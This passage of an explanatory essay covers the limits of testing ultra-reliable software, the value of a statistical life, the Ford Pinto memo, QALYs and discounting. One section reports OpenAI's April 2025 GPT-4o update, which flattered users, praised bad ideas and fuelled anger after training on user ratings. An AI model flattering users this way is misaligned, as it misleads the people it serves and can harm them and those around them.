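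The rule holds only if the trials resemble real use. The Medfusion dosing error appeared only after staff performed a specific sequence of actions. Bench tests that never included that sequence could have run for three million infusions, or even thirty million, without revealing the fault.

It also holds only for the version the maker tested. A repair usually removes a fault, but it can add a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, write that the only apparent way to be confident in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Later repairs also improve reliability less, since the faults that show up often are removed first. In one military-style command and control system they examined, testers needed nearly 12 times as much running time to make the average interval between failures 3.7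 times as long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

### Failure rates too low to test

Critical equipment on an airliner must typically have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even a system that only just meets this requirement would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 30 years across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and each aircraft has many such systems. But by the 3/n rule, showing by testing that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

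In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined possible ways around the problem and found that none helped much. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and even 10,000 copies running side by side would need 114 years to produce one failure.

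Testers can instead extrapolate. They record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, fit a curve and predict when the program will be good enough. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli found that the curve reached the target failure rate after 23 bugs were removed. But the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years of testing. For the six programs they considered, the testing time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. All these estimates assumed that the curve kept its shape far beyond the data.

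One way to try to avoid very long tests of a program is to have separate teams write three versions and let the majority decide. Suppose each version fails once in a million executions and runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two of them fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance could be as high as one in 100, a million times higher, even though each version's own failure rate is unchanged. Testing can show which figure is right only by observing joint failures, which requires the enormous running times that the three versions were supposed to avoid.

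There is good evidence that versions fail together. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each, and more than one version failed on the same input far more often than if the failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that one team got wrong was probably difficult for other teams too. That difficulty is a shared cause of failure, like the stuck sensor in the tank.

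Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely have to act. If a system handles one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to meet their target. An emergency shutdown system could come close to these conditions, but a flight computer cannot, because it handles ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a clean test. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another t hours is:

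t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, must more or less believe before the test that the system is that reliable.

That belief would need to come from other evidence, such as the developer's record. But if a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one succeeds is only 11/12. Mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of error, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but by much less than the several orders of magnitude that Littlewood and Strigini thought necessary.

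### The replies

People have used the argument to support opposite conclusions. Some engineers concluded that asking for failure probabilities in software wastes money and invites self-deception. Others used it to defend aviation regulators' practice of setting a numerical target and then accepting software whose developers followed approved procedures, without any demonstration that the software meets the target. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, as admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

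Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected both positions. Deciding which procedures give better assurance means judging how often the resulting systems will fail, so refusing to state a probability does not remove the need to estimate one. They still thought their basic message was right, but conceded that the limits had moved because cheap computers can now simulate very long test runs. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. If that program is faulty, even a billion simulated hours could show nothing. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, though other researchers had often attributed one to them. The limit for a shutdown system of a few lines of code is different from the limit for a national air traffic control network.

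Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replied more directly that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He added that where they can, merely following a standard may cause them to miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with the 1993 papers, which were about extremely low failure rates. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in 10,000 uses takes only 30,000 failure-free trials, which for many products a computer can run in an afternoon.

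The failure rate an engineer must demonstrate depends on how many people will use the product and how bad a failure would be. For some decisions, a loose bound is enough. The pump company's programmers, for example, only had to be confident that their patch had less than a 20% chance of introducing a new fault. Where a decision depends on a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours, Littlewood and Strigini saw few honest choices. The operator can leave the system out of service, or use it with limited confidence that it is safe enough. Regulators can also openly set a weaker requirement for the system's first years, which lets the public debate whether the risk is acceptable.

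## Putting a value on death, injury and harms without a price

The pump company's programmers only had to compare deaths with deaths, but usually one side of the comparison is money, time or convenience. A safer valve makes a car more expensive, and a month's delay reduces a software company's sales. To decide whether the added safety is worth it, an analyst needs an exchange rate between deaths and money, and perhaps others for burns, lost privacy or misplaced trust.

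### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total amount a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the VSL is $10 million.

VSL = payment per person ÷ reduction in each person's risk = $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million

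The R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, quotes the US transport department's version of this example. In the version from the US Environmental Protection Agency, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, for a total that is also $10 million.

The two examples agree only if people pay ten times as much for ten times the safety. That assumption is reasonable for small risks but fails for large ones. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death probably does not have the $5 million that the formula implies for a 1 in 2 risk, and might refuse any sum to accept certain death. The VSL is a rate for small risks spread over many people. It does not measure what a particular person's life is worth, or what a company owes a family after killing someone.

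The current version of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which took effect in March 2026, sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. The whole 56% increase comes from adjusting for prices and real incomes, since the method has not changed since 2013. The US health department also updates old evidence. Its *Standard RIA Values 2025* (2025) starts from a literature review with 2013 as its base year. A figure dated 2025 may therefore be weak evidence of how people feel about risk in 2025.

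### Wages and surveys

The transport department takes its figure from wages. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, gives the arithmetic behind the 2012 value: if workers receive an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, 10,000 of them receive $9.1 million for the one death they can expect. To find the $910, economists compare the pay of many workers in jobs of differing danger:

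annual pay = a + b × annual risk of death + effects of education, industry, region and so on

The coefficient b is the VSL. Dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in many ways that affect pay, and if the economist does not account for one of them, b will wrongly include its effect. Workers must also know the risk and have other jobs available, or their pay will not reflect how much they mind the risk.

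Some critics doubt that the extra pay exists. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, objects to a newspaper's example of lumberjacks who earn an extra $1,000 a year for work that kills one in 1,000. Those numbers would give a VSL of only $1 million. *Risk Without Reward* (2021), by Peter Dorman and Leslie Boden, makes the broader argument that many workers in dangerous jobs get little or no extra pay because they lack the power to demand it. If so, a low premium reflects workers' weak bargaining power, and the true VSL could be well above the measured one. People who mind danger less are also more likely to take dangerous jobs, which lowers the estimate applied to everyone else.

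Choosing among the studies adds another bias. In *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi (2018) compares all the published estimates with the "best" one from each study, because researchers may prefer results that look plausible. In *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life*, Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026) argue that taking the median of studies that differ widely creates an illusion of consensus. This is a fair criticism of any agency that publishes one number without a range.

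Their other objection is that in the wage model, a matching pay cut cancels the worker's gain from any safety improvement. This objection is weaker, because the improvement still produces a gain for the employer. If the pay cut equals what the safety is worth to the worker, the worker breaks even and the employer saves the risk premium.

The main alternative is the stated-preference survey, which asks people what they would pay for a given reduction in risk, or has them choose between options with different prices and risks. Surveys can cover retired people and risks that no job involves. But respondents don't have to pay what they offer, and many give similar answers whatever the size of the risk. If someone offers $100 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk and also $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk, the first answer gives a VSL of $1 million and the second $10 million. William Desvousges and colleagues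 found an extreme case in 1993, when they asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

Governments that cannot afford a new survey often reuse estimates from earlier ones. OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* describes how to combine existing studies. People with less money would pay less to reduce their risk of death, so a poorer country gets a lower VSL. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, therefore tell analysts to report who gains and who loses alongside the total.

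### Life-years and quality of life

A single VSL gives the same weight to preventing the death of a 20-year-old and of a 90-year-old. The alternative is to value each year of life gained. If a typical person in the wage studies has T years left, and r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst reduces future benefits, then:

VSL = value of a life-year × [1 − (1 + r)^−T] ÷ r

With a VSL of $14.2 million and 40 years left, the value of a life-year depends heavily on r:

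| Discount rate | Value of one life-year |
|---|---|
| 0% | $355,000 |
| 3% | $614,000 |
| 10% | $1.45 million |

Viscusi estimates the value of a statistical life year at $600,000 to $800,000 with a 3% discount rate, according to the abstract of a new paper posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*, 2026). The value more than doubles at a 10% rate and is much lower without discounting, as in the table.

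Whether an analyst counts deaths or years of life can decide the result of an analysis. In an invented example, a hospital can buy air filters that give 1,000 very frail patients six more months each, or new pumps that save 20 patients with 40 years ahead of them. If each death postponed is valued at $14.2 million, the filters are worth $14.2 billion and the pumps $284 million, a fifty-fold difference. If each life-year is valued at $700,000 and discounted at 3% a year, the two are worth about the same, $350 million for the filters and $324 million for the pumps.

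Neither approach avoids a judgement about age. Viscusi has criticised "arbitrary senior discounts", and lists the EPA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission among the agencies whose age adjustments he considers inappropriate. The commission's 2024 guidance had recommended counting a child's death at twice the adult value. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew the guidance in February, citing weak evidence and "the appearance of improperly inflating benefits". But using one value for everyone is also odd, because it makes each remaining year of an 80-year-old's life worth several times as much as each remaining year of a child's.

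Health economists measure the harm from injury and illness in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, death as 0, and a year in poorer health as something in between. To find that number, researchers might ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a given condition. If the answer is eight, a year with the condition counts as 0.8, and someone who lives with it for 40 years loses eight QALYs. England's drug assessor, NICE, long used a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY to decide which medicines the health service should buy. This is far below Viscusi's range, partly because NICE considers what else the health service could do with its limited budget.

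QALYs also have the troubling consequence of giving less value to extending a disabled person's life. If a disability lowers someone's quality-of-life rating to 0.6, a treatment that gives them ten more years counts as six QALYs, while the same ten years for a healthy person count as ten. A utilitarian who trusts the 0.6 rating has to accept this, but many disabled people rate their own lives much higher than healthy people imagining the same disability do.

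The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) uses a simpler method, valuing each grade of injury as a fraction of a death. A "serious" injury counts as 10.5%, or about $1.5 million at today's VSL. We can use this figure to assess the safety warning from the discussion of aggregation, which took two seconds from each of 100 million users, or about 56,000 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, that time is worth $1.1 million, so preventing one serious injury would justify the warning, provided that people read it and that two seconds from each person really add up to a loss.

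### Ford's 1973 memo

The best-known use of a price on life is a memo that Ford analysts wrote in 1973 about fires after car crashes. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reprints the calculation:

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
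| Vehicles saved from fire | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

Ford's memo was for the regulator, concerned American vehicles in general, dealt with rollovers instead of rear-end crashes, and did not mention lawsuits. The common account, which is wrong in almost every part, is that Ford knew its Pinto, a cheap small car, tended to catch fire when hit from behind, and worked out that paying the victims' families would cost less than an $11 repair. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected this account in 1991, and WardsAuto, a trade publication, summarises his findings. The table's figure of 12.5 million cars and light trucks should also have raised doubts, since it is about 25 times the Pinto's yearly production.

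Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), the magazine article that made the memo famous, reported that Ford had attached it to a letter to the Department of Transportation. But it also stated that the $11 change would have helped in rear-end collisions, and that company accountants had found retooling more expensive than "paying out millions to survivors". The common account probably grew from those statements.

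Ford took its $200,000 value for a death from an outside source. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, had put the cost to society of a road death at $200,725 in 1972. Mother Jones' *What's Your Life Worth?* lists the components, including $173,300 (86%) for lost productivity and $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering. The magazine could not find anyone at the agency or at Ford who could explain the $10,000. Viscusi traces Ford's figure to court awards instead, but the regulator's total matches it almost exactly. His criticism applies to both sources, because a figure based on lost earnings measures what other people lose and leaves out nearly all of what living is worth to the person who dies. He puts the VSL at about ten times a worker's lost earnings.

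How much higher would the value of a death have had to be to change the result? If V is that value, the two sides are equal when:

180V + $12.06 million + $1.47 million = $137.5 million, so V ≈ $0.69 million

US consumer prices have risen a little over sevenfold since 1973, so this break-even value is about $5 million in 2025 money. Today's value of $14.2 million is nearly three times as much, so by the current method the change was worth making. Ford's $200,000 is about $1.5 million in the same terms.

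This verdict also depends on how much less Americans would have paid for safety in 1973, when they were poorer. US output per person, after inflation, is now about two and a half times what it was then. If the VSL grew in proportion, today's figure corresponds to about $0.8 million in 1973, only just above the break-even value. If it grew with typical wages, which have risen much more slowly, the benefits of the change easily exceed its costs. A better figure was hard to find at the time. One of the first wage studies, published by Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen in 1976, produced an estimate of about $200,000 in 1967 prices, which was low partly because the study covered unusually dangerous jobs. Ford's analysts used a bad number, but it was the official one, and the early research did not clearly contradict it.

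Mother Jones disputed other inputs. A burn specialist told the magazine that fires leave ten people with burns for each one they kill, where Ford's table has one. With ten burns per death, the benefits rise to $158 million and exceed the cost. The magazine also cited a rubber fuel-tank liner that would cost $5.08 per car. That would cut the total cost to $63.5 million, which is still more than the benefits Ford calculated. Ford had tested the liner in rear-end crashes, and it isn't clear that it would work as well in rollovers.

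Later evidence on burns is more favorable to Ford. Parsons (1983), in *Evaluation of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 301-75, Fuel System Integrity*, a study for NHTSA, estimated that US car fires after crashes caused about three serious injuries for each death. Ford's conclusion changes only if there are more than roughly eight serious injuries per death.

Parsons's other results are much less favorable to Ford. The fuel-system standard the industry had resisted was preventing 400 deaths and 520 serious injuries a year at $8.50 per car, or $85 million in total. Even if the injuries are given no value, that is about $213,000 per death prevented, or roughly $100,000 in 1973 prices. The standard would have passed a cost-benefit test that used Ford's own value of life. It covered front, side and rear crashes as well as rollovers, so Ford's calculation could still have been right for rollovers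 alone. NHTSA evaluated the standard again in 1990, and the figure of 400 deaths is best treated as a first estimate.

None of this shows that the Pinto's fuel tank was safe, and the memo did not discuss the tank. According to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), which draws on Schwartz, the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars each year, close to the 7.3 for small cars in general. But in another comparison, which counted only deaths in rear-end fires, the Pinto was about 22% above its rivals. Jurors saw the memo in a case about a rear-end fire and reacted to it much more strongly than these numbers would suggest.

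### Taking safety away

Viscusi argues that the VSL may be only a minimum for defects, because people often demand more to accept a loss than they would pay for an equal gain. Paying for a safer car is a gain in safety, while a hidden defect is a loss of safety the customer thought they had bought.

His example is General Motors, which recalled cars in 2014 because a faulty ignition switch could shut off the engine. The company had linked the switch to 13 deaths. At the value of $9.1 million per death then in use, preventing them was worth $118 million, more than the estimated $100 million cost of a recall. By January 2015 the administrator of the settlements had accepted 50 death claims, which raises the value to $455 million. Valuing deaths from defects more highly would not have changed this decision, but it could change one where costs and benefits are closer.

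Economists call the two amounts willingness to pay and willingness to accept. Income explains part of the gap, since people can't pay more than they have but can ask for any amount. Another part seems to come from a dislike of losses as such. The gap matters more for health or privacy than for a litre of milk, which is easy to replace.

The value people put on privacy can depend heavily on whether they already have it. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that did not, and let them swap. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, turning down $2 for their data. Only about one in ten of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity.

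A company that asks what users would pay for privacy has already assumed that it owns their data. If users own the data, the company should instead ask how much they would accept in exchange for the data, and that amount will usually be higher. This is the baseline problem again, but calculation cannot settle it here because the choice of baseline depends on a view about who has the right to the data.

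### Attention, autonomy and break-even values

Time has a rough market price, but the value of attention depends on what people would have done with it and on what everyone else is doing. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, found that US students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it. But on average they would pay $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, give it up. An analyst who used only the first figure would count TikTok as a net benefit to these students, although the second suggests that they would be better off without it.

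Autonomy is even harder to value, because a product that influences what people want also changes the answers they give in a survey. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the platform for four weeks. The users reported slightly greater well-being, and afterwards they asked for less money to stay away. It is unclear whether a desire theorist should count their wishes from before or after the break, whereas a hedonist would go by the reported well-being instead.

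When a benefit has no credible price, it can still help to calculate its break-even value, the value at which the benefits would equal the costs. The US Department of Justice did this for its 2010 rules on access for disabled people, instead of trying to price dignity. It calculated that one requirement on toilet doors would break even if wheelchair users valued the added independence and the avoided humiliation at just under five cents a visit, and few people would value them at less.

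The same method works for data. Suppose a navigation app could earn $3 million by selling the location histories of ten million users. The sale does net harm if users lose more than 30 cents each on average, counting rare disasters. If the sale has a 21% chance of leading to one death, for example because a violent former partner buys the data, the expected harm from that risk alone is about $3 million at today's VSL.

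Break-even values are most useful when they are absurdly high or low. If the value had been $40 per user, reasonable people could have disagreed about it, and the company would have learned only what they disagreed about.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The updated model praised bad ideas, validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well on its standard evaluations and that users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. None of the evaluations before release measured flattery, but some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of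 the good evaluation and user-test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The most obvious mistake was to treat an unmeasured harm as zero. A deeper problem was that harmful agreement raised the measured score. As part of the update, OpenAI had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement when they get it, but the harm comes later or falls on someone else, such as the relative they quarrel with. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

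A break-even value would have let managers compare the testers' unease with the scores on equal terms. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If the update was worth one cent a week to each of them, it produced $5 million a week in benefits. If it did real damage to one user in 100,000, it harmed 5,000 people a week, and the benefit and harm would be equal if the damage averaged $1,000 per person. The one cent and the one in 100,000 are invented, but with numbers like these, managers would have had to ask how bad "slightly off" could be. OpenAI chose a more direct remedy, saying it would be willing to block a release because of qualitative signals even when the metrics looked good.

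### The objection that some things have no price

Several critics object to pricing itself. The political scientist Steven Kelman argued in *Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique* (1981) that declaring something "not for sale" is one way of valuing it, and that putting a price on it reduces that value. He also thought an act could be right even when its costs exceed its benefits, for instance because it respects someone's rights.

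Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), holds that people value things in different ways, such as respect, love and use, and that money is a suitable measure only for things we use. She also rejects the standard reading of wage studies, arguing that a parent who takes a dangerous job to feed a family is meeting a responsibility, and that the wage does not show how much the parent values being alive.

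In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argue that pricing health and nature makes weak protection look scientific. In a later paper with Rachel Massey, they argue that cost-benefit analysis would probably have rejected some of the best past environmental decisions, including the early US restrictions on leaded petrol, because nobody could yet quantify most of the harm.

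Defenders of pricing reply that every decision implies a price, so refusing to state one only hides it. A regulator who rejects Ford's $11 change acts as if preventing a death were worth less than $0.69 million, and one who requires it acts as if it were worth more. Viscusi quotes an example from Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court, in which a rule costs $100 billion and saves ten lives a year for 40 years, or $250 million per life. Breyer calculated that someone equally keen on safety would pay an extra $48,077 for a car that was only 5% less likely to kill its occupants. The cost per life matters because money for safety is limited. If the same $100 billion went to measures that cost $5 million per life, it would save 20,000 people instead of 400.

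The reply is convincing for decisions like these, about how much to protect people from small risks when they also pay for the protection through taxes or prices. But it proves less than its defenders often claim. Someone who refuses $1,000 for their vote has not shown that they value it at more than $1,000, because they may refuse any sum, or refuse to treat the vote as something to sell. An implied price also doesn't show whether people consented. If a company reads private messages without asking, calculating that each user lost only 30 cents does not address the complaint that the company had no right to read them. A utilitarian would reply that the complaint matters only through its effects on people's lives, but this is the point on which Kelman and Anderson disagree with utilitarianism.

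The case of leaded petrol can be used to argue for or against pricing harms. The failure that Ackerman and Heinzerling describe came from missing numbers. When the EPA did price the harm in 1985, the estimated benefits of removing most of the remaining lead far exceeded the costs, and the analysis helped to justify a faster phase-out.

### What happens when a value is left out

In January 2026, in its analysis of new limits on pollution from gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It said that its earlier analyses had given a false impression of precision, and that it would keep estimating emissions but would not put a dollar value on their effects until it trusted its models enough to do so.

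The EPA left the value of a statistical life (VSL) unchanged but stopped applying it to these two pollutants. *How Much Is A Life Worth?*, an American Thoracic Society podcast by lung specialists, describes this as the agency "essentially dropping" the VSL to zero. That is not quite accurate, but the effect on the total is the same, because an official who adds up the dollar figures counts the cost of pollution controls and nothing for health.

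Payson and colleagues share the agency's concern about false precision, and it has some basis. Estimates of deaths from air pollution rely on statistical studies of large populations, and some of those studies are poor. The blog post *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* dismisses a well-known study from China, but adds that this is no reason to think air pollution has no effect on life expectancy.

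A break-even calculation shows how much the uncertainty matters. In 2024 the EPA estimated that a stricter limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 at a cost of about $590 million. That is about $131,000 per death prevented, less than 1% of the transport department's VSL. The limit would cost more than it was worth only if the estimate of deaths prevented were more than 100 times too high.

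Many of those who die from air pollution are old or already ill, so an analyst might prefer to count life-years. At $700,000 per life-year, the limit's benefits equal its cost if each of the 4,500 people lives about ten weeks longer. If the true number of deaths were a tenth of the estimate, each person would have to gain a little under two years. Whether they would gain that much is open to debate, and the EPA could have had that debate by publishing a range.

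Ackerman and Heinzerling also wanted the government to stop pricing lives, but to decide by other means, such as requiring the best available pollution controls. The EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the benefits but still reports the costs of pollution controls in dollars, even though forecasts of those costs are uncertain too.

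## Adding up gains and losses across people and over time

Even after an analyst has put a number on every gain and loss, adding them up is difficult because the people who gain are often not the people who lose, and some of the gains and losses arrive decades later. A plain sum gives a dollar lost by a cleaner the same weight as a dollar gained by a surgeon. The analyst may also count a death in fifty years as a small fraction of a death today, depending on the discount rate, a percentage that few readers of the analysis will notice.

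### The Kaldor-Hicks test

The strictest test for approving a project requires that nobody loses from it, and almost no engineering project would pass. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, now called the Kaldor-Hicks test. A project passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do so. This is roughly the case whenever the gains, measured in money, exceed the losses, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis applies this test.

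In a hypothetical example, a rail company closes its ticket offices and sells cheaper tickets through an app. One group of 100,000 passengers, who earn £80,000 a year, save £50 each. Another 100,000, who earn £20,000 a year and most of whom cannot use the app, lose £30 each through higher fares and wasted time. The gains total £5 million and the losses £3 million, so the change passes a cost-benefit test with a net gain of £2 million.

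If the company collected £30 from each winner and gave it to a loser, nobody would be worse off and a utilitarian would have no objection. Without the payment, a utilitarian has to consider how much the money affects each person's well-being. Someone on £20,000 will probably lose more well-being from losing £30 than someone on £80,000 gains from an extra £50, in which case the change lowers total well-being even though it passes the test.

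### Weighting money by income

A distributional weight corrects for this by making a pound count for more when it goes to a poorer person:

weight = (average income ÷ person's income)^η

The exponent η (eta) sets how fast the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. If η is 0, a pound is worth the same to everyone. If η is 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, so a 1% pay rise does everyone the same amount of good. With an average income of £40,000, the rail example comes out like this:

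| η | Weight for those on £80,000 | Weight for those on £20,000 | Weighted gains | Weighted losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | £5.0m | £3.0m | +£2.0m |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | £2.5m | £6.0m | −£3.5m |
| 1.25 | 0.42 | 2.38 | £2.1m | £7.1m | −£5.0m |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 2.83 | £1.8m | £8.5m | −£6.7m |

The verdict changes once η exceeds about 0.37. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the UK finance ministry, Freeman and Groom (2026) put the plausible range for Britain at 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25. Anyone who accepts that range should reject the closures as they stand.

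The exponent can't be measured the way a failure rate can. Hammitt, in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, notes that no objective method exists for comparing well-being between people, and that every way of estimating how the value of money varies with income requires strong assumptions. A weight can reflect only how much good an extra pound does, which is all a utilitarian cares about, or it can also include the extra concern a prioritarian would add for people who are badly off.

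Weights can also make a wasteful project look good. Suppose a scheme takes £1 million from taxpayers on average incomes and produces £500,000 of benefits for people with half that income. At η = 1.25, those benefits count as £1.19 million, so the scheme passes. Giving people the £1 million directly would do twice as much good, but the analysis will show this only if it includes a cash transfer as an option. Some economists conclude that analysts should ignore distribution and leave it to the tax and welfare systems. That is sensible where the government compensates the losers, but it seldom does so for losses such as the closure of a ticket office.

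### Official guidance on weights

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, rewrote its guidance on cost-benefit analysis in November 2023. The final version kept a recommendation for using distributional weights, according to Xie's *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. *Viscusi Circular A-4 peer review comments and guidance for future revisions* called the weights the "most problematic component" because they would turn a test of efficiency into something else. OMB withdrew the new version in February 2025 and returned to its 2003 guidance, according to Susan Dudley of George Washington University. Under that version, agencies should describe who gains and who loses, but the totals are unweighted.

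Britain, by contrast, has moved towards using distributional weights. An earlier edition of the Green Book, quoted in the Department for Transport's *DfT audit distributional weight analysis think piece*, called weighting "challenging" and told officials to present weighted results alongside unweighted ones. The 2026 edition more strongly encourages officials to use weights where they are relevant, according to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) explains that decision makers must also consider distributional effects. In June 2026 the official exponent was 1.3. Freeman and Groom found that departments used weights inconsistently and recommended that they use them routinely.

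In *Advice on guidance peer review of draft Circular A-4 regulatory analysis*, one of the American peer reviewers took a middle position and wanted an unweighted main estimate, with any weighted estimate as a supplement, because a single combined number can hide both efficiency and distribution. Printing both totals seems right, whichever comes first. A manager who sees +£2 million next to −£5 million can tell that the disagreement is about who pays.

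### Why a later dollar counts for less

Discounting shrinks future amounts before the analyst adds them to present ones. At a discount rate of r a year, a benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of:

B ÷ (1 + r)^t

When an analyst applies this formula to deaths, small differences in the rate have enormous effects:

| Discount rate | A death in 50 years counts as | A death in 100 years counts as |
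|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5% | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 3% | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 7% | 0.03 | 0.001 |

At a 7% discount rate, preventing one death today is worth more than preventing 29 deaths in fifty years. The 3% and 7% rates come from the American guidance of 2003. The 2023 version replaced them with 2%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, and at that rate a death in fifty years counts as 0.37 of a death today.

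For money, there are good reasons to discount. Someone who invests $23 at 3% above inflation will have about $100 in fifty years, so a $100 repair bill due then costs $23 today. People in the future will also probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do them less good. The British formula combines this with two other reasons:

r = δ + ηg + L

Here δ (delta) is impatience, the preference for having things sooner. ηg accounts for rising wealth, where g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. L is an allowance for risk. In February 2026, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) set the rate at 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%. The government has since cut it to 3% and accepted 15 of Freeman and Groom's 23 recommendations in full, according to the University of York (2026). The two economists had thought 2% growth was out of date and used 1.5%. They also subtracted half a percentage point because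 the possibility of an economic disaster makes saving for the future more valuable.

The ηg term is a distributional weight that counts gains to future people for less because they are expected to be richer, like the well-off rail passengers. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year, people in fifty years will have 2.1 times as much as people today, and at η = 1.25 an extra pound for them counts as 39p. Freeman and Groom therefore want the same η used for comparisons across time and between people alive now. An agency that discounts because future people will be richer, but refuses to give extra weight to a poor person's pound today, applies the principle only where it favours present people.

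The same reasoning gives a lower rate for projects that mainly benefit people when they are poorest. Freeman and Groom therefore recommend 1.5% for pandemic preparedness and similar protection against disasters.

### Why lives are different

Most of these reasons do not apply to deaths. Lives cannot be invested to grow over time as money can. Hayden Holmes, a health economist, says in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* that people cannot trade, save or bank health like money, and that many would accept slightly worse health now for better health later. Rising wealth is not a reason to discount future deaths either, because a year of life is not worth less to someone with a higher income. HM Treasury's February guidance therefore left out the wealth term for health and discounted health effects at 1.5%.

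Freeman and Groom would drop the separate rate. They prefer to convert health into money for each year, let its value grow as people become richer, and discount it like everything else. With growth of 2% and a discount rate of 3.5%, this gives almost the same result as the 1.5% rate. At the new 3% rate, the value of future health would shrink by only about 1% a year. An analyst who discounts deaths at the full rate but keeps the value of a statistical life fixed makes a mistake under either approach.

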